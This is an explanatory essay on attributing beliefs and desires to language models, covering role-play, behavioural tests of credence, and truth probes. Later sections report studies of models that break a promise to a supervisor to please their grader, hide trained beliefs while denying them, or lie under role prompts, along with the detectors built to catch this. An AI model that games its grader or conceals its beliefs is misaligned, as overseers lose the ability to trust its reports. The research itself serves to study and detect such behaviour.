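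Keeling and Street think characters are real but exist in the conversation between user and model, not inside the model. They begin with two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a queen and the other as a bard. It is simpler to predict the game by attributing beliefs only to the two players than by attributing them to the queen and the bard. With a chatbot, they argue, attributing beliefs to the character is necessary for good predictions. Their argument works only if no simpler explanation is available, and Goldstein offers one.

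### Goldstein's agents

In a comment on the Substack blog pauldfr, the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests that people talk of role-play because they mistakenly look for one set of beliefs and desires that fits a whole model. He would attribute beliefs and desires to individual agents, "roughly individuated by the conversation". The assistant and the villain are then different agents in different conversations. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold that these beliefs and desires are real, even if nothing inside the system has the structure of a belief. They compare them to tectonic plates, which exist if the best theory of geology includes them.

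This choice of bearer strengthens the case for attributing attitudes at all. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), by Goldstein and B. A. Levinstein, treats as crucial whether a model's outputs are stable enough for us to explain them as promoting goals. The chatbot's answers about the high street are unstable across all its conversations, but stable within Ana's and within Tom's.

We can make anything look consistent by dividing it wherever it contradicts itself, so we might suspect a trick here. If the chatbot had changed its answer when Tom complained, we could have counted two agents in his conversation as well. Goldstein needs a reason for the boundary that doesn't depend on consistency. One such reason is that what a user types can affect everything later in the same conversation, and normally nothing outside it.

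But the boundary doesn't always fall where the beliefs change. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman expect a chatbot to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to want whatever its prompt asks for. That account wouldn't predict the conversations that drift, without instruction, towards a character who claims to be conscious and has different desires from the assistant. "Roughly" also leaves some cases open. If Ana keeps both versions of a reply and continues from each, one conversation becomes two, and Goldstein would have to say whether the agent she began with is either of them.

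### Agents that keep notes

Many agents save notes that they can read in later conversations. Suppose one reads Ana's survey on Monday and saves the conclusion that closing the street would help. On Friday, in a new conversation, it finds the note and drafts a timetable for the closure. Evidence from Monday has led to action on Friday, so the belief has to be attributed to the whole agent, including its notes, and not to the notes alone.

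If Tom uses the same agent, it may save his conclusion too and rely on whichever note it finds. It would then have contradictory beliefs, rather like Ana when she knew both the day and the closing time but still set off for a shop that was shut. But unlike the shared assistant, it could compare the two notes, look up figures from more towns and correct one of the notes. Shanahan has suggested that such additions matter. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he observes that a simple chatbot can't walk over and see whether a pot is full of water, and that we need less caution about the word "belief" as systems gain senses and ways of acting. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he adds that a longer life and a lasting memory might narrow the gap between playing a character with desires and having desires.

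On Lewis's view, we also need to know what kind of thing the bearer is, because a state counts as a belief if it does what beliefs do in typical members of that kind. A model's weights may be the only ones of their kind, with nothing to compare them to. A conversation has millions of others like it that use the same weights, so we can find out what an internal state usually does and treat an odd case like the faulty calculator. For a character, the result can depend on which conversations we compare. Suppose a state that leads to the answer "yes" in nearly all conversations leads to "no" whenever the model plays a particular villain. The state may still be the belief that the answer is yes if we count the villain as an exception among all the model's conversations, but it may be the belief that the answer is no if we compare only conversations with that villain, where leading to "no" is normal.

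## Testing an attribution by a computer system's behaviour

Suppose a software company uses an agent to write programs. When the agent finishes one, we ask it how likely the program is to pass the company's checks, and it answers 80%. This answer might report a credence of 0.8, or it might be text that has nothing to do with the agent's decisions. To find out, we can compare what the agent does with what an agent with that credence would do.

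### A program and its checks

The agent can ship the program to customers or hold it back. Shipping gains 1 point if the program passes its checks and loses L points if it fails, while holding it back gains and loses nothing. If the agent wants points and its credence that the program will pass is p, its expected gain from shipping is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

If p is 0.8, this is 0.8 − 0.2L, which is positive when L is less than 4, so the agent's choice should flip at L = 4. But if it flips at L = 1, the agent is choosing as if its credence were 0.5.

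| Loss if the program fails (L) | Expected gain from shipping, credence 0.8 | Expected gain from shipping, credence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 6 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Only losses between 1 and 4 separate the two credences. An experimenter who tried 0.5 and 6 would see the same choices either way.

The calculation assumes that the agent values the stakes linearly, so that losing 4 points is four times as bad as gaining 1 point is good. If it instead gave each lost point four times the weight of a gained one, then with a credence of 0.8 its choice would flip at L = 1, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 × 1 is zero. To test the credence without assuming linearity, we can use Ramsey's tickets and offer the agent the same stakes on drawing a red ball from a bag in which 80% of the balls are red. If its credence in the program is 0.8, its choice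 should flip at the same L for the bag as for the program, whatever weight it gives to losses.

We can test other attributions in much the same way:

1. State the belief and the desire together. Here, the agent gives the program a 0.8 chance of passing and wants points.
2. Work out what they predict in several different tasks. The agent should also choose this program over one with a known 70% chance of passing, and should warn a customer who is relying on it that it might fail.
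3. Vary the wording, the evidence and the stakes separately. Writing "release" instead of "ship" should change nothing. If a trial run goes badly and the stated probability drops to 60%, the flip should move to L = 1.5. Raising L should affect the choice but not the stated probability.
4. Find a rival explanation and a case where it predicts something different. Perhaps the model gives "80%" for almost any program and holds programs back whenever a prompt mentions a large loss. If so, the bad trial run will change neither the number nor the choice.

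People often forget to check whether a simpler explanation fits the behaviour. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the simpler explanation looks better. They suspect that a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is similarly producing a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything.

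### Stated probabilities and actual choices

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran a test much like the shipping example on nine models, using 500 cases from each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

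The model received 16 separate prompts for each case. In three it had to judge how likely something was, and in the other 13 it had to make a decision. Most of the decisions came in matched sets. For example, in one prompt the model was to act if the probability was above 20%, in another missing a real case was four times as bad as a false alarm, and in a third it could take a bet that would gain 4 points or lose 1. Someone who simply maximised expected points would treat all three alike.

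Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number for each case that would predict a model's answers to all the prompts. They estimated it from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put roughly 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers per case didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the percentage the model stated had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

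The weaker models were much less predictable and were also sensitive to wording. They often acted only at a higher probability if the prompt described the decision as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have degrees of belief, though not held directly as probabilities. This seems fair if how readily they act still rises and falls with the inferred number. But the matched decisions only called for action at probabilities of a third or less. Shipping at L = 4 requires a credence of 0.8, so we know less about how the models would handle such a choice.

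A test can also avoid assumptions about how the model values the outcomes. Suppose the agent gives each of ten programs an 80% chance of passing but ships only five. If those five pass more often than the other five, the agent's choices reflect information that its stated probabilities left out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for this in four medical tasks. They asked models how likely a patient was to have a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

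In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision carried some extra information about the patient. Using it reduced the error in predicting who had the condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and by about 5% or 6% for the other models. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices moved steadily in one direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly followed this pattern in nine combinations and clearly violated it in only one.

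Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model believes what it says. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass the test for extra information, and a sophisticated deceiver could pass both tests. They compare a pass to a failed attempt to disprove the model's report.

A model's predictions about its own choices may be less reliable than its predictions about programs or patients. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compares the probabilities a model gave for its own choices with the choices it made, and finds that the two imply markedly different relationships between price and demand. Perhaps the model can't put its preferences into numbers, just as people can't say exactly how strong theirs are. So if an agent says it would ship at L = 3, we should still offer it the choice to see whether it does.

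### Consistency across versions of a question

A single rewording is weak evidence, because a model might happen to handle it well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) compiled 136 sets of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, and used the answers to estimate how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, which means sixteen correct answers in a row.

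| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time, since 0.978 to the sixteenth power is about 0.70. It does much better because its mistakes cluster. It nearly always gets a given version right every time or wrong every time. Among the 12 best models, most sets that caused any trouble did so in only one version.

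These figures are weaker evidence about belief than they may seem. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, and someone who miscounts mugs can still have a stable belief about how many there are. The versions in a set often have different correct answers, so they don't test the same belief four times. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one model had got wrong. The 8% of wrong answers in which a model solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered one, or went along with a false premise, are more relevant. They suggest that the model was repeating a stock answer and had formed no belief about the case it was given.

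Consistency also depends on how much reasoning a model does before it answers. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for sixteen correct answers rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. The reasoning can lead to different conclusions on different occasions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. If our agent says 80% in one conversation and 60% in another, it may have reached a different conclusion each time and acted consistently on both.

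In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One reply they give is to count each conversation as a separate agent, and the results on reasoning give this some support. The other is that a model might have one stable goal in all its conversations, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different users without believing them. This could be true, but it is too easy to apply after the fact, because we can usually imagine a user whom the model's answer would have pleased. To test it, we would have to predict what the model will do when pleasing the user conflicts with something else it might want.

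### Finding out what an agent wants

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss experiments by Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. An earlier version of ChatGPT offered more if it had already played the responder. A later version didn't change its offers, but as the responder it would accept less if it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests planning but doesn't prove it. That seems right, because the earlier rounds were in the conversation and could have changed the tone of what followed without changing any goal.

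Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use a richer example in *AI Wellbeing*. Park and colleagues built a simulated town called Smallville and filled it with agents that record their observations, consult a language model and plan each day. One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that we could hardly explain what these conversations had in common without appealing to the goal.

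The goal explains the conversations, but we already knew about it because someone had written it into the agent's description. We still need to find out how far it guides the agent when the obvious plan fails. If the venue closed, an agent that wanted a party should look for another venue, whereas one that was only acting out a typical day of party planning might keep inviting people to the closed one. Coding agents offer more evidence of this kind, since they run tests and revise their plans when something doesn't work.

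Goldstein and Levinstein still have doubts about coding agents because users set the agents' goals, the agents often start each session with no memory of the last one, and their behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions. The first point is a weak objection, since an employee can want to finish a job that someone else assigned. The patchwork is a bigger problem because it might lead an agent to pursue a goal under one prompt and ignore it under another.

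One way to test whether a model has a particular goal is to change what it believes and leave the goal alone. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to find out whether models aim to please their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs during training. This is normally hard to tell because the grader usually rewards what users and developers want.

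Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what each party likes, so neither copy can imitate an AI in the text. The researchers had to teach opposite preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too, and might then follow the grader's preference to please users.

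The researchers applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish the work only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise, taught that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
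| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Another possible explanation is that later versions are more easily swayed by documents of any sort. Højmark and colleagues tested this with questions about coding style. The grader's influence grew during training, but the model's preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against EU law. They also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom or what each model had been trained to please.

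This is good evidence that the late version's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. It doesn't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, just as Ana's taking her umbrella doesn't show whether she minds getting wet or only arriving at work in damp clothes. The figures also depend on the documents, since both sets made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often.

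### Playing a part

Højmark and colleagues could have put the grader's preferences in a prompt, which would have been much simpler. But the model might not have believed the prompt, or might have recognised a test and done what it thought the experimenters wanted.

Smith and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell what a prompt has done. When they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba, it maintained this under most questioning but could change its answer when they gave it convincing evidence that it wasn't Qwen. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen had a different effect. They conclude that the original prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false claim to be Qwen wasn't a lie.

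Smith and colleagues contrast this with prompts from MASK, a set of tests for dishonesty. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it described its own ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as a novelist might. When they told Gemini that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. When they asked who might have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

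Asking a model to stop role-playing is a useful check, but the request can influence the answer by suggesting that the model was playing a role. It would be better to combine the request with new evidence. Suppose a prompt describes our agent as a confident release manager, and the agent says the program has an 80% chance of passing. We could show it a failed trial run without mentioning the role. If its estimate stays at 80%, the estimate is probably part of the role.

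### Accepting a claim without believing it

A system can also rely on a claim for a task without believing it or playing a role. When Ana plans a garden party, she may assume that it will rain and hire a tent, even though she thinks it will probably stay dry. Philosophers call this acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

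Suppose the agent is writing an announcement for the new program and treats it as settled that the program will pass. We could try the following changes.

| Change | If it has a credence of 0.8 | If it has only accepted the claim for the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| A trial run fails | It becomes less confident and less willing to ship | It may go on writing as if the program will pass |
| We multiply both the gain and the loss by 1,000 | Its choice still flips when the loss is four times the gain | It may stop relying on the claim |
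| A customer asks whether the program is reliable | It mentions a risk of about one in five | It may give a quite different estimate |

Changing the stakes can change a believer's choices even when its credence stays the same. For example, an agent with a steady credence of 0.8 will ship at L = 3 and hold back at L = 5. To detect acceptance, we therefore need to check whether the credence implied by the agent's choices changes, not just whether the choices do. That is why the table multiplies the gain and the loss by the same amount. If the agent gives extra weight to very large losses, we can repeat the comparison with the bag of balls.

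Variation between contexts isn't conclusive either. Friedman and Duede mention that beliefs may be fragmented, as Ana's were when she set off for a shop that was shut. If the agent cites a risk to the customer but ignores it in the announcement, it may have failed to connect two beliefs. Reminding it of the risk while it writes the announcement would help to test this. An agent with fragmented beliefs should then correct the announcement, but one that has accepted the claim for this purpose might deliberately leave it unchanged.

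### Tests that resemble ordinary use

Friedman and Duede propose that researchers should first study what models do across many realistic situations, a method they call ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis. They take the idea from neuroscience. Some fish find their way in the dark with weak electric fields, and biologists had studied them by applying electrical signals to the whole body. When the biologists observed the fish catching prey, they found that such broad signals mainly served for communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they tested the fish with narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

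For a language model, Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as the environment. They suggest varying the model's training and standing instructions, the kind of request, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation the model has access to. Behaviour includes how a model uses its tools as well as what it writes. They think this approach could help us predict and steer models even if we never settle whether models have mental states.

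We could move the shipping example into an ordinary coding job and let the agent give up points for an early check that reveals whether the program will pass. Suppose L is 1. If the agent's credence that the program will pass is 0.8, shipping straight away is worth 0.6 points. With the check, the agent would ship only a program that passes, which is worth 0.8 points before deducting points for the check, so the check is worth up to 0.2. If the credence is 0.5, shipping straight away is worth nothing and the check is worth up to 0.5. If the check uses up 0.3 points, an agent with a credence of 0.8 should ship without it, and an agent with a credence of 0.5 should run it. We can therefore learn which credence better fits the agent without asking it for a probability or describing the choice as a bet.

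Realistic tests are harder to interpret because several things tend to change at once in an ordinary job. An agent that buys the check may doubt the program, or it may be following an instruction to run every check it can afford. We would need to repeat the job without that instruction, and with a program that the agent has good reason to trust. We should also judge by the record of which tools the agent used, since Friedman and Duede warn that models' descriptions of what they did are often misleading.

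## Testing an attribution against a computer system's internal states

Our coding agent could pass every test of its behaviour without having the belief we attribute to it. A table like Block's could list exactly the choices that an agent with a credence of 0.8 would make, yet contain nothing that works like a belief. If a belief is an inner state with a certain role, we also need to find its realiser, the state that occupies the role. Finding Ana's would have to wait for advances in neuroscience. With a language model, anyone who has the weights can record the internal activity, change it, and run the same prompt again to see how the output differs.

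Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give another reason to examine a model's internal states. We can encourage Ana to report her real credences by paying her for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought models did too little for us to learn much from their behaviour. That reason is weaker now that agents run programs and make choices with consequences, but access to their internal states is still an advantage.

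### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it belief-like.

| Condition | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state mostly marks sentences correctly on subjects the model should know about | It marks "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" alike |
| Coherence | The marks fit together across "not", "and" and changes of wording | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" false |
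| Uniformity | We can read the state in the same way whatever the subject | Our method works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as a believer would, to work out what to write | Changing the state makes no difference to the output |

A state can meet each condition to different degrees, and none of the first three is enough to identify a belief. On settled questions, the true claims are also the ones that are easy to check online and that most Westerners believe, so a state that tracked either of these properties would look just as accurate as one that tracked truth. We can test coherence even when we don't know the answer. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way must be either even or odd, so a state that represents both claims as true is incoherent. But coherence isn't enough either, because the sentences that are true in a novel can also be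 coherent.

For a functionalist, use matters most. Ana can have many false beliefs, and her brain might store beliefs about cities and numbers quite differently. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy partly because true beliefs would help explain why models succeed, and they admit that they require uniformity to make the state useful to us. A state that lacked accuracy and uniformity might still be a belief, but it would be hard to find.

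### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a property from the model's internal activity. To build one for truth, researchers can proceed like this:

1. Collect simple sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Run the model on each sentence and record its activity at one layer, usually at the last word or the full stop, where the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, each recording is a list of 4,096 numbers.
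3. Average the recordings for the true sentences, average those for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The resulting list of numbers is called a direction.
4. Score a new recording by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results. A high score counts as "true".
5. Test the probe on sentences about other subjects, and on sentences with a different structure.

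The probe takes only the recordings as input, not the sentences. Other ways of training a probe all need labelled examples or some substitute for labels.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, had good reason to expect that a probe would find a difference between true and false statements in a model's internal states. A model that has just produced "The sun orbits the Earth" can predict the next sentence better if it registers the mistake, because the text may well go on to call this an old misconception. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later showed that a model could learn this distinction because it helps with prediction. They trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised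 individual facts and then, much more slowly, learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions.

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false sentences about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a classifier to tell which sentences were true from a language model's internal activity, using five topics at a time for training and the sixth for testing. It got 71% of the sentences right on average for one model and 83% for another. When they instead showed a model a few labelled examples and asked it about the next sentence, it was right at most 56% of the time, so its internal activity seemed to contain information that its answers didn't.

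### The trouble with "not"

None of those sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the classifier's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained it on some other negated sentences. The classifier had therefore not learned to detect truth in general.

To see how this can happen, suppose each recording contains only two numbers. The first is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. The second is positive if the city and the country belong together and negative if they don't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". If we train a probe only on sentences without "not", it will rely on both numbers, because they always have the same sign in those sentences. The table shows how it would score two true sentences at different layers. Recordings for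 false sentences have the opposite signs, so subtracting their average from the average for true sentences gives a direction that is twice the first recording in each row, such as (2, 4) at the early layers.

| Layers | Recording for "Paris is in France" | Recording for "Paris is not in Spain" | Score of the first | Score of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 10 | −6 |
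| Middle | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 | 0 |
| Later | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 10 | 6 |

At the early layers the probe would classify the second sentence as false, and at the middle layers it would do no better than chance. If we trained it on both kinds of sentence, the second number would cancel out of the averages and the probe would rely on the first.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2-13B's internal activations for true and false sentences about cities. In early layers, the direction from false to true for sentences containing "not" was opposite to the direction for sentences without it. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and eventually lined up.

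In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the failure by proposing two directions, a general truth direction and one that reverses when a statement is negated with "not". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, checked every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and his colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more than the reversing one. The two directions therefore seem to be a stage in the processing, which makes them weaker evidence that the model has two competing notions of truth.

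Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were only detecting probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, so false negated sentences are often more probable than true ones. They trained a probe on sentences about cities, with and without "not", and it correctly classified 96% of negated sentences about Spanish words in one model and 99% in a larger one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the test with a classifier given only the wording of the sentences, which scored 50%, no better than guessing.

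In the same comparison, a probe trained on "x is larger than y" sentences classified only 7% of "x is smaller than y" sentences correctly in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. The probe for the smaller model seems to have learned to detect whether the first number was larger rather than whether the sentence was true.

### Where truth probes stand now

Later studies have found more limits. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Given a true and a false sentence, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored the true one higher only 57% of the time. A probe trained on the longer lists did so 82% of the time, so the models' internal states contained information that the first probe didn't detect. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement also almost completely changed the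 direction that separates true statements from false ones. The models tested had at most 9 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

Two other studies of robustness reach similar conclusions. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that when a model knows fewer of the facts, a single direction captures less of what a full probe can read. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's on altered statements and argues that the classifiers rely on superficial resemblance.

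A harder test is whether a probe still scores true answers above false ones when the model is playing a character who denies the truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told models to play flat-earthers, medieval physicians and other characters with false beliefs. They then inserted true and false answers after the same instruction and recorded the models' internal activity. In a second test, they asked for a sum in square brackets and compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, for example, they compared "(13)" with "[11]". The table shows how often four probes of Llama 3.3 70B scored the true answer above the false one.

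| What the researchers trained the probe on | Answers under the same character | Correct answer in the wrong brackets |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 88.5% | 10.5% |
| Facts following an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 43.8% | 17.0% |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 32.8% | 14.1% |
| True and false statements, plus questions the model had orders to answer wrongly | 97.6% | 100% |

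In the bracket test, the first three probes usually favoured the wrong answer that obeyed the instruction. They seem to track obedience, which normally goes with honesty. The first must also track something else, since it usually favoured the true answer even when that was out of character. Von Klinski and colleagues trained the fourth probe, their own, to separate truth from obedience, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. Its success with the characters is more impressive, because it suggests that a model playing a flat-earther still carries information about what the ordinary assistant would say. This doesn't show that the flat-earther has no beliefs of its own, because the researchers defined belief in advance by what the assistant consistently says.

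A belief that training has taught a model to hide is even harder to detect. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs or habits. One treated its user as a woman. When the user asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it chose the feminine forms, but it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. This is good evidence of a hidden belief, because the model used the information in a task unrelated to the denial.

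Probes and a method based on the probabilities of the model's answers were typically 81% to 85% accurate when models were lying because a prompt told them to. On the trained models, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Another language model that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 82%, though partly because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

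### Information and use

Even a perfect probe would show only that a state carries information. The mud on Ana's boots carries information about recent rain, but it may play no part in her decision to take an umbrella. Chalmers distinguishes two sources of content. On information principles, a state is about whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. For example, certain cells in the eye and brain respond to edges. On use principles, a state's content depends on what it causes. Correlation works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. Use tends to be compatible with several contents, as we saw with Karl's bubble. Many theories therefore combine the two.

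To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers change that state and see how the model's output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave a model some statements labelled true or false, followed by the unlabelled statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which made the last statement true. Then they copied internal activity from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time, to see which copies pushed the model towards answering "true". Activity at the end of the statement had a strong effect, so they searched there for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. By altering activity along the direction they found, they could make the model treat false statements as true and vice versa.

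This shows that the model uses the state when it labels a statement, but Ana's belief does much more than that. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a better test, in which someone who wants to stay dry can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. They offer this as an illustration and say we don't yet have comprehensive tests of use.

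A small language model trained on the board game Othello is a simpler case. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or describing the board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that probes could still read from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers then changed this activity to represent a black piece on one square as white. The model's next moves suited the altered board better than the board that its list of moves would have produced. The model therefore has an internal state that carries information about the board and guides its moves.

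Later work by Neel Nanda and others complicated the question of what the model's internal states represent. Friedman and Duede report that probes give very different results if researchers label the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The two descriptions are interchangeable once we know whose turn it is, but one may be much easier for a model to use. Work by Yuan and Søgaard in 2025 found that some of the Othello results generalise. The Othello results remain some of the clearest evidence of a belief-like state, though in a domain where there is little to do except choose a legal move.

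### Moving the Eiffel Tower

The Othello board changes with every move, so the model holds it in its activity. Lasting facts have to be stored in the weights, just as Ana's belief about the rain has to be stored somewhere while she thinks about her keys. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find and change one such fact in the model GPT-J.

Researchers gave a language model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and recorded its internal activity as it produced "Paris". They then scrambled the activity for the tower's name until the model no longer gave that answer. When they restored the original activity one piece at a time, they found that restoring it at certain middle layers did the most to bring "Paris" back. They then adjusted the weights at those layers so that the model would say "Rome".

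The edited model also recommended flying to Rome to see the tower. We would expect this of a belief about where the tower is, which would combine with a wish to see it to produce travel advice. But given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "Eiffel". Chalmers adds that such edits seem to affect words more than concepts, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

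A person who thought the Eiffel Tower was in Rome might also fail to think of it when asked to name a Roman tower, but we would expect her to think of it eventually, perhaps when planning a walk round the city. The edit seems to have created a connection from the tower to Rome that plays only part of the role of a belief. Training on thousands of documents may work better. When Højmark and colleagues did this in 2026, it changed what their models did in tasks that the documents never described. But a model can role-play many characters with the same weights, so it is still difficult to say whose belief has changed.

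### A log of thoughts

All these methods test one proposition or one kind of proposition at a time. Chalmers proposes a much more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would take the facts about a system's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and keep a running list of its propositional attitudes. His sample log for a chess program contains four entries:

| Kind of entry | Content |
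|---|---|
| Goal | To win the game |
| Judgement, with credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | To move the queen to f8 |
| Action | The queen moves to f8 |

A full log of a system's attitudes might never end, because anyone who believes that it will rain arguably also believes that it will rain or snow, and so on for any other alternative. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones. A better log would also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

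Probes can't produce a log like this, because we have to decide what to look for and supply examples with known answers. A probe for the queen's position wouldn't reveal a plan we hadn't thought of. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. They are networks that describe a model's activity using a few features from a very long list, and researchers interpret the features afterwards. A 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet used a list of 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed to have an interpretation, though Claude itself interpreted them. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and also to some other bridges. When researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge constantly.

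But knowing which concepts are active in a system isn't enough to tell which thought it represents. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents an order to kill humans or an order not to. Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on this in 2024 by finding how a model connects names with countries in short invented descriptions. They could then read off a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy" without training a separate probe for it. This works only for the names, countries and relations they had prepared for.

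We would also have to find out what attitude the system takes toward what it represents. If our coding agent represents the program failing its checks, it might expect the failure, be considering it for the sake of argument, or be trying to cause it. Researchers can train a probe for belief on sentences they know to be true, but they have no similar list of a model's goals. They could train models to have certain goals and use those as examples, though Cooney and colleagues' results suggest that a probe trained this way might not work on goals that arose differently.

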